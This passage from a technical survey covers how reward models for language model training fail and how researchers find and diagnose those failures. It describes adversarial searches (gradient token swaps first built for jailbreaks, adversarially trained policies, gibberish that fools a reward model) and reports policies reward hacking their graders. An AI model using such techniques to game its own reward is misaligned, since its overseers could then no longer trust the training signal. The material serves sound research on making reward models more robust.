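| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

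The control was useful because ordinary pairs alone produced 60–71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs helped the two older models more clearly, adding 5.3 and 4.4 points beyond the control. They added less than half a point on either benchmark for the Skywork model, which could easily be noise. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than two points for all three models.

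These results show that training against such biases helps some reward models. It's unclear whether the automatic search was necessary, because the results include no comparison with targeted pairs built from a standard list of biases such as length and confidence.

### What a description proves

A description of a bias can pass every test and still be wrong about what the reward model responds to. For example, every edit that adds a quotation also adds words, a claim and a named source, and any of these could be raising the score. The described attribute may be a special case of a wider bias, or it may only accompany the one that changes the score.

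Wang and colleagues followed up one such case, in which the search had found that the reward model favours quotations from named officials when the question is about a made-up event. They suspected a wider preference, so they tested an attribute they wrote themselves, the presence of specific invented details that aren't obviously wrong. Such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, about twice the effect of the quotations. That increase corresponds to a predicted preference of 93% for the version with invented details, but the judge chose that version in only 16% of pairs. They speculate that this kind of preference is one reason language models learn to sound more convincing during RLHF.

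Several of the other biases could arise simply because the reward model scores longer refusals above curt ones, regardless of content. The printed sample includes three pairs each for invented quotations, mistakes that get people caught, and advice to see a mental health professional. In eight of these nine pairs, the original answer is a short refusal or a statement that the model can't verify something. One refusal grew from five words to 29 when the rewriter added mistakes that lead to discovery. This explanation is less likely for the invented details, because the researchers told the rewriters to keep the length the same and not to change whether the answer refused.

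*RewardExplainer* has a clearer example of a misleading edit. One explanation it tested, using the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", was that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. The lower-scoring response was confused about whether cattle have wings. The rewriter added a plain statement at the start that cattle can't fly, and the score rose by 2.7, but this edit made the response more accurate as well as more direct. In the opposite test, the rewriter moved the direct answer out of first place in a response that was already correct, and the score fell by 1.3. This drop is better evidence for the explanation because the edit changed little except the order.

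An investigator can separate such possibilities by adding different text to the same responses. For the invented quotations, three extra edits would do most of the work:

| Text added to "I can't verify that" | Explanation supported if the score rises as much as with the invented quotation |
|---|---|
| A sentence of the same length that makes no claim | A preference for longer non-answers |
| The same invented claim, without a quotation or speaker | A preference for specific claims |
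| A quotation from a named official that adds no claim | A preference for apparent sources |

If none of the three edits matches the original effect, either the original description is more credible or the effect depends on a combination of them. These edits wouldn't show whether the reward model prefers false details specifically or details in general, because a made-up event has no true details. Testing that requires comparing accurate and inaccurate details of equal length about real events.

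A description of a bias should also include the kind of prompt it applies to. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces reverses for workplace emails, and nobody has yet explained why. Wang and colleagues noticed that the preference tends to appear on conversational prompts that ask for plain text, but they found no clear effect on their how-to and emotional support topics. The text-level cause of this bias will be only partly known until someone finds the attribute of the prompt that determines its direction.

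## Searching for wrong responses that score high

The searches in the previous section began with a description of a bias and then tested it. An investigator can also search for failures first and describe them afterwards. For a prompt x, she looks for false positives, which are responses y that have a high r(x, y) but that the reference standard rejects. False negatives, which are good responses with low scores, also matter because training steers a policy away from them.

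Raising a response's score is easier than making sure the response is wrong. A computer can measure the score thousands of times, but a very high-scoring response might simply be very good, and human raters can't check every candidate. Three kinds of search handle this problem differently.

| Search | What it needs | What marks a find as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token swaps guided by gradients | The reward model's weights | Nothing, so someone has to check |
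| A policy trained to find failures | Scores from two reward models | A low score from the second reward model |
| Decoding guided by the reward model | Scores for partial responses, and a policy that reliably writes good or bad answers | The policy that wrote it |

### Swapping tokens by gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) began as a way to get past the safety training of chat models. In that use, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, the algorithm looks for a string that makes the model start its answer by agreeing to a request. Christian and colleagues replaced that goal with a reward model's score, which the search can push up or down:

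1. Start from any string of the desired length, such as a row of x's.
2. At each position, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token to the network.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would change the score at that position, and keep the k most promising.
4. Make a batch of candidates, each with one random position changed to one of its k tokens.
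5. Score every candidate, keep the best, and go back to step 2.

With g as the gradient at a position, the estimate in step 3 is

change in score ≈ g · (embedding of the new token − embedding of the old one)

This estimate is accurate for tiny changes to the embedding but often wrong for token swaps, which are large changes. The algorithm therefore uses it only to make a shortlist. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), which applied GCG to language models, ran 1,000 rounds with 256 candidates each on strings of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 evaluations, about as many as trying every token in Gemma's vocabulary once.

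Christian and colleagues ran the search on one reward model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from their single-token ranking. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the best single token scored 4.6, while strings of two or three tokens reached 9.0 and 9.4. Many of the top strings were ungrammatical, and several contained emoji. As with single tokens, noncommittal answers scored high on both "best" and "worst" prompts, and strings of programming tokens scored low, down to −17.0.

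GCG only swaps tokens, so the starting string sets the length of the final string. It also affects the final score, which was 9.7 from one starting string and 9.3 from another for the same open-ended question. A GCG result therefore shows that a score is reachable, but a higher-scoring string may exist.

It is less clear whether these strings are errors, because a plausible one-word answer surrounded by stray symbols is odd but not exactly wrong. The investigator still has to use both the reward model and the reference standard to compare each string with an ordinary good answer to the same prompt.

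### Training a policy to find failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built the check for wrongness into the search. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. After rescaling both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they reward each response with

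R1 − λ · R2 if R1 > T, and otherwise R1 minus a large constant

R1 is the score from the reward model under test, R2 is the score from the second reward model, and T is the average score that the model under test gives to ordinary responses to the prompt.

The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Suppose λ is 10 and T is 0. A response that scores 2.0 from the target model and 1.5 from the second model earns −13, while one that scores 0.5 and −2.0 earns 20.5. The search therefore favors text that the second model scores very low, as long as the target rates it above average. This works well for finding wrong responses that the target accepts, but it does not search for the responses that the target scores highest.

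Disagreement between reward models is a poor predictor of quality in ordinary text. In a synthetic test that used a third reward model as the reference standard for quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for an ordinary policy's responses and −0.70 for the Adv-RM policy's responses. Small disagreements are mostly noise, but large ones usually mean that the response is bad. Adv-RM keeps only responses whose disagreement is far above the normal range.

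Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models that had done well on RewardBench. An attack succeeds if the target scores the adversarial response above another response to the same prompt but the reference standard ranks it lower. One baseline, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The other is a policy trained against the target in the normal way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table gives success rates in percent.

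| Target | TextFooler, human raters | Over-trained policy, human raters | Adv-RM, human raters | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20 | 20 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13 | 24 | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 18 | 18 | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human results come from only 50 samples per method, but the gap to the baselines is far too large to be chance. For the 70B model, Llama 405B confirmed an unusually low 24%, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the same examples may also fool judges. The 70B model was also the only target built on a Llama model, so the judge may share some of its errors. An investigator who had relied on that judge would have thought the 70B model fairly robust.

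Each target had a different fault. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. These descriptions summarise examples, so they are only hypotheses about the cause. All three would be easy to test. For example, a program can strip the punctuation from 500 ordinary answers in seconds.

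The attacks hardly transferred from one reward model to another. Transfer involving the Skywork model was weak, and there was none between the two Nemotrons. This fits the other evidence that reward models have different faults, but the experiment's design explains part of the result. The attacks on Nemotron 340B used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second model, so the search kept only responses that the 70B model scored low, which left almost no chance of transfer to that model.

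The researchers then paired about 1,000 adversarial responses with good ordinary ones, labelled the adversarial ones as rejected, and trained new reward models from scratch with these pairs in the training data. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a normal reward model, although their best quality rose only slightly. Using more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

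When an attack stops working, that is good evidence that the faults it used to find are gone. It is only weak evidence that the two reward models share no errors, because this search can't detect errors they have in common.

### Letting the reward model steer the writing

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method in which the policy that writes the response determines whether it is good or bad, and the reward model under test steers the wording. REFORM uses neither gradients nor a second reward model.

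To find a false negative, they start with a policy trained on the preference data, which should write good answers. At each step they take its five most likely next tokens, add each to the response so far, score the results, and continue with the token that gives the lowest

r(x, response so far) − α · log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text readable, and α sets its weight. The plus sign printed in the paper is probably a typo, because in a minimisation it would favour unlikely tokens. To find a false positive, the method starts with a policy that should write bad answers because it was trained on the same data with the labels reversed, and then chooses tokens that raise the score.

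A 200-token response takes 1,000 scores this way. Reward models are trained on complete responses, so the score of an unfinished response only roughly predicts its final score.

The finished response has to change a ranking in the original data. A false negative (a good response that scores low) must score below the response that raters rejected, and a false positive (a bad response that scores high) must score above the one they chose. Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models built from Mistral 7B, using two datasets about helpfulness and safety. REFORM found false negatives more effectively than random edits or the attribute-based rewrites of Jiang and colleagues. For false positives, those simpler methods also worked, and REFORM covered fewer cases. Considering ten or more tokens at each step instead of five improved coverage but made the text less readable.

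They then generated failures from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, added them to the data, and retrained. Accuracy on normal test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. On average, the retrained models were more stable when a language model lengthened responses or misspelled, repeated or capitalized harmful words in them, though they did slightly worse with capitalization. In the printed examples, however, the language model changed the prompt as well as the response, so this test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of changing the response.

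Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failures but not their causes. The other searches have the same limitation.

### From one example to a cause

A single find differs from a normal response in many ways, and most of them don't matter. An investigator can narrow them down as follows:

1. Delete one part at a time and record how far the score drops.
2. Replace the parts that matter with neutral text of the same length, in case only the length counts.
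3. Put those parts into an ordinary response and see whether its score rises.
4. Repeat this for many finds and group those that depend on the same kind of part.
5. Describe what each group has in common, and test the description on fresh counterfactual pairs.

Suppose a search finds a wrong answer that scores 6.0, while a correct answer to the same prompt scores 4.0. The wrong answer restates the question, makes a false claim and ends with an offer of further help.

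| Version of the wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0 |
| Without the false claim | 5.9 |
| Without the closing offer | 5.7 |
| Without the restated question | 3.1 |
| Restated question replaced by other text of the same length | 3.3 |

Restating the question adds 2.9 points to the score, and length explains at most 0.2 of them. The false claim barely lowers the score, which is a separate fault. If adding a restatement to the correct answer raises its score from 4.0 to 6.5, and 22 of the 30 wrong answers the search found depend on a restatement for their high scores, she can test whether restatements raise scores more generally. She does this by scoring a few hundred ordinary answers with and without a restatement. She needs new answers because the search selected for unusual scores, so the effect measured on the answers it found is probably larger than it is elsewhere.

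One of Christian and colleagues' strings is already a small experiment of this kind. It is the top word from the single-token list, enclosed in the marks that produce bold text. The word scored 4.56 on its own and about 9.05 with the marks. That difference of roughly 4.5 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 99% for the bold version. The same marks appear in four of the six highest-scoring short strings, so this model may overrate bold text in general. Scoring a few hundred normal answers, each with and without a bold phrase, would test this.

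The cause assigned to a failure can also be wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang describe a case in which a user asks for help with a cyberattack. Both responses in the original data help, and they score 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM's response is a refusal with capitals scattered through its words, and it scores −1.21. The researchers attribute the failure to the capitals, but the response is also the only refusal of the three. If raters in this dataset often chose helpful answers to harmful requests, the reward model may have learned to give refusals low scores. Scoring the same refusal with normal capitalization, and one of the helpful answers with scattered capitals, would separate the two explanations.

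Deleting parts can mislead as well. If a response contains its trigger twice and one copy is enough, deleting either copy doesn't change the score, and the investigator may conclude that neither matters. The opposite problem occurs when the score depends on several parts together. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to produce long nonsense that Skywork-V2-8B scores very highly, then cut the texts off at different lengths. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, and the full 2,048 scored over 30. They conclude that the effect depends on length, but they cut only from the end, so the last 256 tokens might be enough by themselves. Cutting from the beginning would show whether they are.

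When a grader uses a written rubric, the search can record part of the explanation for each failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) requires the attacking model to write a response that earns full marks and to name a defect in it. One model checks the marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is present and serious. The investigator can then look for the criterion that should have caught the defect. A reward model has no list of criteria to read, so knowing the defect doesn't explain why the score was high.

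### Whether strange strings matter

The objection to single-token scores also applies here. A policy would almost never write most of these strings, especially with a drift penalty, so errors on them should do little harm.

Results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) support this. They ran a faster version of GCG on Starling 7B, an open reward model. The best string scored 2.24, while a Llama 2 chat model's own text averaged 0.33. The chat model gave the string a log-probability of −1,340. If the string filled the allowed 133 tokens, this is equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 24,000 per token, close to that of a random guess from the model's vocabulary.

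The usual drift penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain 0.019 points of reward. (The paper gives a gain of 0.026, which doesn't match its own subtraction.) With the same drift, the policy could instead write only the best one in 630,000 of its normal responses and gain far more. Writing the string every time would increase reward net of the penalty only if the penalty were below about 0.0014 points per nat.

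Kwa and colleagues prove that a drift penalty can fail to give this protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. A policy can then write responses with an error above t only c/t of the time. This raises its average score by about c however large t is, while the drift shrinks towards zero as t grows. The policy therefore gains reward with almost no penalty, without becoming more useful. This can't happen when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous.

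The main reply to the objection is that optimisation actively searches for such errors, so their rarity in ordinary text is weak protection. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how far this can go. Their policy learned from scores alone, with no penalty for drifting. To move it away from normal language, they passed its output through a fixed substitution that turned each token into another one. Average scores on Skywork-V2-8B, with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts for comparison, were:

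| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Substituted text before training | −18.2 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 |
| Substituted text after training | 43.8 |

All 800 of the trained policy's responses were nonsense, and all of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The reward model doesn't give high scores to nonsense in general, as its score for random tokens shows. Reinforcement learning found particular patterns that the reward model overrates, and did so without access to the model's weights.

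This is strong evidence that the errors exist and that a policy can learn to produce them, but weaker evidence that ordinary training would lead to them. Normal policies have no substitution that turns fluent text into gibberish, and most developers would notice a model that answered in gibberish. A drift penalty might also have stopped the policy from learning to produce such text. If each of the 2,048 tokens added about as much drift as those in the Starling string, the whole text would add some 20,000 nats and score 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. The break-even penalty would then be about 0.0013 points per nat, nearly the same as before. The real drift is probably lower, because the texts repeat themselves and repetition is easy for language models to predict.

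Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied errors closer to ordinary use. They tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. Policies trained on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. Giving near-perfect scores to solutions that are almost all wrong is an error, even though the low accuracy may partly reflect how hard the problems are.

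Bukharin and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the failures found by search resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Their over-trained policy usually wrote good responses with small quirks such as excessive formatting, so ordinary training rarely produced failures as severe as the ones their search found. Yet reward models retrained on the responses from the search held up for longer in ordinary training, which suggests that those responses have something in common with the errors that normal policies exploit. Part of the benefit could come from adding any bad responses to the data, but a baseline that added responses to unrelated prompts helped less.

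An investigator can check each high-scoring wrong response individually without settling the question in general. She can compute its log-probability under the policy and compare the penalty for drifting that far with the reward gained. More usefully, she can test whether the attribute that raised its score also raises the scores of fluent text. A policy writing one particular string of symbols is of little concern, but if bold text or a missing full stop also raises the score of normal answers, a policy can learn to exploit it within a few steps of where it starts.

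## Finding the internal representation that carries the error

Controlled pairs and searches can show that an attribute such as bold text raises a reward model's score, but they can't show what inside the network carries the effect. The easiest place to look is the last step of the computation, where the head uses weights w and bias b to turn the final activation h into the score w · h + b.

An investigator can use a probe to isolate one direction in h for an attribute she has already named. Alternatively, she can use a sparse autoencoder, which learns thousands of features from h without labels, and then look for the features involved in the errors.

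### Removing one direction

The simplest probe is a difference of means, as in the padding example at the start:

p = (mean h with the attribute − mean h without it), scaled to length 1

Suppose the two averages are (4, 5) and (2, 5). The difference is (2, 0), so p is (1, 0). To remove this direction from an activation, she subtracts the part that lies along it:

new h = h − (p · h) p

If h = (3, 4), p = (1, 0), w = (0.5, 0.2) and b = 0, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3. Removing the activation's component along p, which is p · h = 3, leaves (0, 4) and lowers the score to 0.8. The drop of 1.5 equals that component multiplied by the head's weight along p, w · p = 0.5.

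An accurate probe can therefore find a direction that has no effect on the score. The direction (−0.2, 0.5), for example, is at right angles to w. A probe pointing that way might perfectly separate responses with the attribute from those without it, yet removing that direction from h would leave the score at 2.3 because the head does not use it.

It is also easy to test the removal in a way that it cannot fail. On the pairs that produced p, the average score gap always falls to exactly zero, because the average difference between the two groups lies along p and the removal deletes everything along p. Only fresh pairs can test the probe. (In the padding example, a gap of 0.1 could remain only on fresh pairs.)

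### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied this method to five open reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 line, an AllenAI model built on Llama, and an older model built on the DeBERTa network. To test for length bias, they had a Llama model solve grade-school math problems and took one right and one wrong solution to each, both under 200 words on average. The Llama model then lengthened the right solution to about 480 words. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one.

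| Reward model | Short right solution | Long right solution | Long right solution, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance when the right solution is short, so nearly all of its apparent skill on long ones comes from a preference for length. The four newer models penalise length, and the AllenAI model is close to chance when the right solution is long. Removing a direction corrects both biases, because it cancels the effect whether w · p is positive or negative. The correction was weakest for the Skywork model built on Llama, and the change there was not statistically significant. Accuracy with short solutions changed by less than one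 point in the four newer models and fell by 3.7 points in DeBERTa.

A language model rewrote only the long solutions, so they differ from the short ones in more than length. Part of the direction may represent that model's style of elaboration, and rewriting every solution twice would have reduced this problem. The wrong solutions also stayed short, so the data don't cover the more worrying case for a model that favours length, where a long wrong solution beats a short right one.

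To test the effect of hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Adding this phrase only to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across four question sets. Removing the representation brought the penalty for hedging to between −3.6 and 1.8 points in every model.

The reward models remained sensitive to hedging after the removal. On one set of factual questions, the Skywork model built on Llama originally preferred the unhedged version of the right answer almost regardless of whether it could answer the question itself. After the removal, it preferred the unhedged version on 74% of the questions it could answer and 23% of those it couldn't. Apparently, h already contained some information about which answers deserve confidence, but the general penalty for hedging had masked it. The difference was much smaller on mathematics,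 at 60% and 51%.

Removing the whole direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred label tracked correctness. They varied the strength of the removal by multiplying the subtracted part by a number α, where α = 1 is full removal.

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
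|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first of these models but cut it by more than half for the other two, whose confidence labels had already tracked correctness fairly well. The right removal strength depends on the model, and finding it requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

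Linear removal had mixed results on answer-order bias, which Fein and colleagues also count among the biases it can fix. They moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the spread in accuracy. On mathematics, removal cut DeBERTa's spread from 27.7 points to 4.3 but left the Llama-based Skywork model's unchanged at about 7.7. When the options were in running text, the Skywork model was 24.3 points more accurate with the correct option first than with it last, and removal reduced the gap only to 19.1.

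### Where one direction is not enough

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers added "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to the user's message, then checked which answer the reward model scored highest. On questions that a model could answer correctly without a hint, a wrong suggestion changed its choice 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

Researchers fitted a direction in the reward models' internal representations to the difference between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. Removing this direction from the Qwen 8B Skywork model cut the rate of giving in to wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on one question set. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, correct suggestions helped only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On mathematics, removing the direction from the AllenAI model made it give in to wrong suggestions more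 often and benefit from correct ones less often.

This isn't surprising, because a direction for agreement in general covers both agreeing with the user when they are right, which is correct, and agreeing with something false, which is the fault. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent classifier for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and its score usually fell close to 0.5 after they removed a single direction.

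Their other difficult case is writing style. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probable the text was under each of ten language models than it typically was under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some were much larger. They suggest that reward models may favour the styles of the models that wrote their training data.

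This is weak evidence, because the test does not hold quality constant. All five reward models, including those built on Llama, correlated most positively with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns unusually high probability may just be better. Fein and colleagues classify style as resistant to linear removal, but they do not report rewards after removing a style direction. Removing one direction lowered their style classifier's scores from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, so the classification seems premature.

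### What the removal costs

Removing the length, answer-order or hedging direction changed accuracy on RewardBench 2 by between −2.2 and +0.6 points, depending on the model. DeBERTa lost the most, but it already scores close to guessing on this benchmark. Fein and colleagues conclude that removal does no significant harm, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, which they say is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The small measured changes are better evidence than the test that removal does little harm.

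Benchmark accuracy also does not reflect a large change in the scores. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction p shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. The removal changes only the component along p, so about three quarters of the gap lay along a direction fitted to a single hedging phrase. Accuracy held up because the same response usually still scored higher.

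The researchers see this narrowing as a sign that removing the direction took out undeserved reward. It could equally mean that the direction represents something broader, such as how direct or competent an answer seems, and that hedging is only one part of it. The narrowing also means that, unless the developer rescales the scores, a policy trained with the usual drift penalty would have much less incentive to improve.

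Best-of-n selection tests reward models in a way closer to actual use. Fein and colleagues drew 64 solutions to each of 807 mathematics problems and had each reward model choose one. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but that gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. Their scores already had almost no correlation with length on these solutions, so there was little to correct. A bias that shows up clearly in constructed pairs may have little effect on which of a policy's own responses the reward model chooses.

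### Splitting an activation into features

A probe can only find a bias that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It learns a dictionary of vectors d and rewrites each activation as

h ≈ f1 d1 + f2 d2 + f3 d3 + …

Each f is a number showing how active that feature is. The dictionary has many more vectors than h has dimensions, but training forces almost every f to be zero for any given text. Substituting this sum into the score formula gives each feature a share of the score:

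contribution of feature i = f_i (w · d_i)

The residual, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, also has a share. The example below splits the earlier activation (3, 4) into three invented features.

| Part of h | Activity f | Vector d | w · d | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 1.0 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Code | 1.5 | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Politeness | 2.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.46 | 1.15 |
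| Residual | – | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The contributions add up to the score of 2.3. If the investigator subtracts the lists feature from h, the score falls by 0.5, to 1.8. If she instead rebuilds h from the other two features, she also loses the residual, so the score falls to 1.45, and she may attribute the whole drop of 0.85 to the lists feature.

The example also shows why removing a direction can take out too much. The lists vector is the same as the earlier probe p, but removing p lowered the score by 1.5, not just by the 0.5 that the lists vector contributed. The politeness vector points partly along p, so its contribution fell by 0.75, and the residual's fell by 0.25. Something similar may have happened with the hedging direction in the Skywork model.

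This breakdown is exact only for activations just before the head. If the autoencoder is on an earlier layer, later layers transform its features in ways that fixed weights can't describe, so the investigator has to edit a feature and run the rest of the network to see its effect.

### From active features to causes

Four recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to reward models. Zhang and colleagues built one into a new reward model, SARM. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features and used them to edit the training data. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) worked on process reward models for mathematics in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) assumed that the investigator has no reward model and reconstructed one from the policy's behaviour.

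| Study | What the autoencoder reads | How the researchers pick features | What they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SARM) | The middle layer of a language model, which becomes the layer just below the head | Features more active in safe responses than in unsafe ones | The feature's weight in the head |
| Shi and colleagues | A layer three quarters of the way through a safety reward model | The same contrast, followed by a rating from GPT-4o | The preference data |
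| Song and colleagues | Layers of two process reward models | A statistical test comparing overrated wrong steps with all other steps | The feature's value |
| Beigi and colleagues | The last layer of the reconstructed reward model | Features that contribute unusually much on known reward hacks | The reward for further training |

The weakest evidence that a feature caused an error is that it was active when the error occurred. SARM's larger version has about 65,000 features and keeps 192 active at a time, so most of the features active during an error have nothing to do with it. Knowing how much each one contributed to the score narrows the candidates but doesn't show which contributions were deserved.

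A feature that is more active on errors than elsewhere is a better suspect, but everything depends on the comparison. Shi and colleagues add up each feature's activity over all the chosen responses and all the rejected ones in a safety dataset, then compute

s = (chosen total − rejected total) / (chosen total + rejected total + C)

C is the average combined total across features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme values. With C at 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 gets only 0.02. GPT-4o then rates the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers keep the 32 with top marks. This method finds features connected with what raters preferred, so an investigator looking for errors would have to replace the chosen and rejected groups with, for example, overrated and correctly rated responses.

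Song and colleagues start from errors, labeling a step as a reward hack if it is mathematically wrong but scores high. One such step scored 0.973 in a solution that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They then run a t-test on each feature and keep those whose average activity differs enough between these steps and all the others.

The weakness is that "all the others" includes every correct step. A feature that only responds to faulty algebra would also differ between the two groups, even though the reward model should give that feature more weight. Comparing overrated wrong steps with wrong steps that scored low would avoid this. The threshold is also easy to pass with enough data. With 5,000 steps in each group, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would be enough.

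Beigi and colleagues compare how much each feature contributes to the score, rather than how active it is. They take a feature's average contribution on known reward hacks, subtract its average contribution on ordinary text, and divide by the standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary text. A feature that adds an average of 0.8 on hacks and 0.2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.2, gets an index of 3. They flag features with an index above 2 that raise the score on hacks. This correctly avoids flagging a feature such as helpfulness that contributes a lot everywhere. But if the known hacks are mostly long answers about medicine, features for medicine will have a high index along with those for length.

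### What happens when researchers change the features

The strongest evidence comes from changing a feature and finding fewer errors. In SARM, the score is the sum of each feature's activity times its weight, with no residual, so an edit is easy to make and its effect is easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the good responses to safety prompts rose, and other scores hardly changed.

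This shows that the feature is active mainly on those responses, since changing the weight of an inactive feature has no effect. The shift in scores is evidence that the feature controls the score, but it doesn't show whether the edited model ranks fewer responses wrongly.

Building the autoencoder in did not make the reward model worse. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the trained autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM beat every model in their comparison, but they left out the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, which scored 89.4 in Fein and colleagues' tests. The bigger limitation for diagnosis is that SARM explains only its own scores, so an investigator can't use it to find out why an existing reward model went wrong.

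Song and colleagues tested whether editing suspect features affects errors. For each step, they set the features to a range of values, recomputed the score each time, and averaged the scores, weighting each by how common the feature values were. Suppose a feature is on in 20% of steps, and a particular step scores 0.9 with it on and 0.5 with it off. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, whether or not the feature was on originally.

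The adjustment lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected other steps. A change that small would leave the impossible constraint on x with a score of around 0.93, but it still helped when the scores guided a search through possible solutions. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of policy and reward model. The average went from 57.3% to 60.2% on a difficult set of problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on an easier one.

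Their method rebuilds the activation from the edited features and discards the residual, as in the second edit to the lists example. When they ran the same procedure on randomly chosen features, the scores hardly moved, so the lost residual can't explain the effect. This control is the best part of the study, but it covers only the changes in score. The accuracy gains would be more convincing with the same comparison.

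Shi and colleagues changed the training data instead of the network. They used the 32 features to rank about 102,000 preference pairs by how strongly each favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels on the top 5%, and trained new reward models. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter version on two parts of RewardBench.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
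| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% with the largest gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% ranked highest by the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Ranking pairs by features lowered safety accuracy the most and didn't lower chat accuracy, which is good evidence that the features identify the pairs that teach safety. The same ranking had a smaller effect when used for repair. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for removing 4% at random. The experiment doesn't show that the original reward model's scores depend on these features, because nobody edited them inside the network. Like the probe at right angles to w, a feature could sort data very well without affecting the score.

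### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

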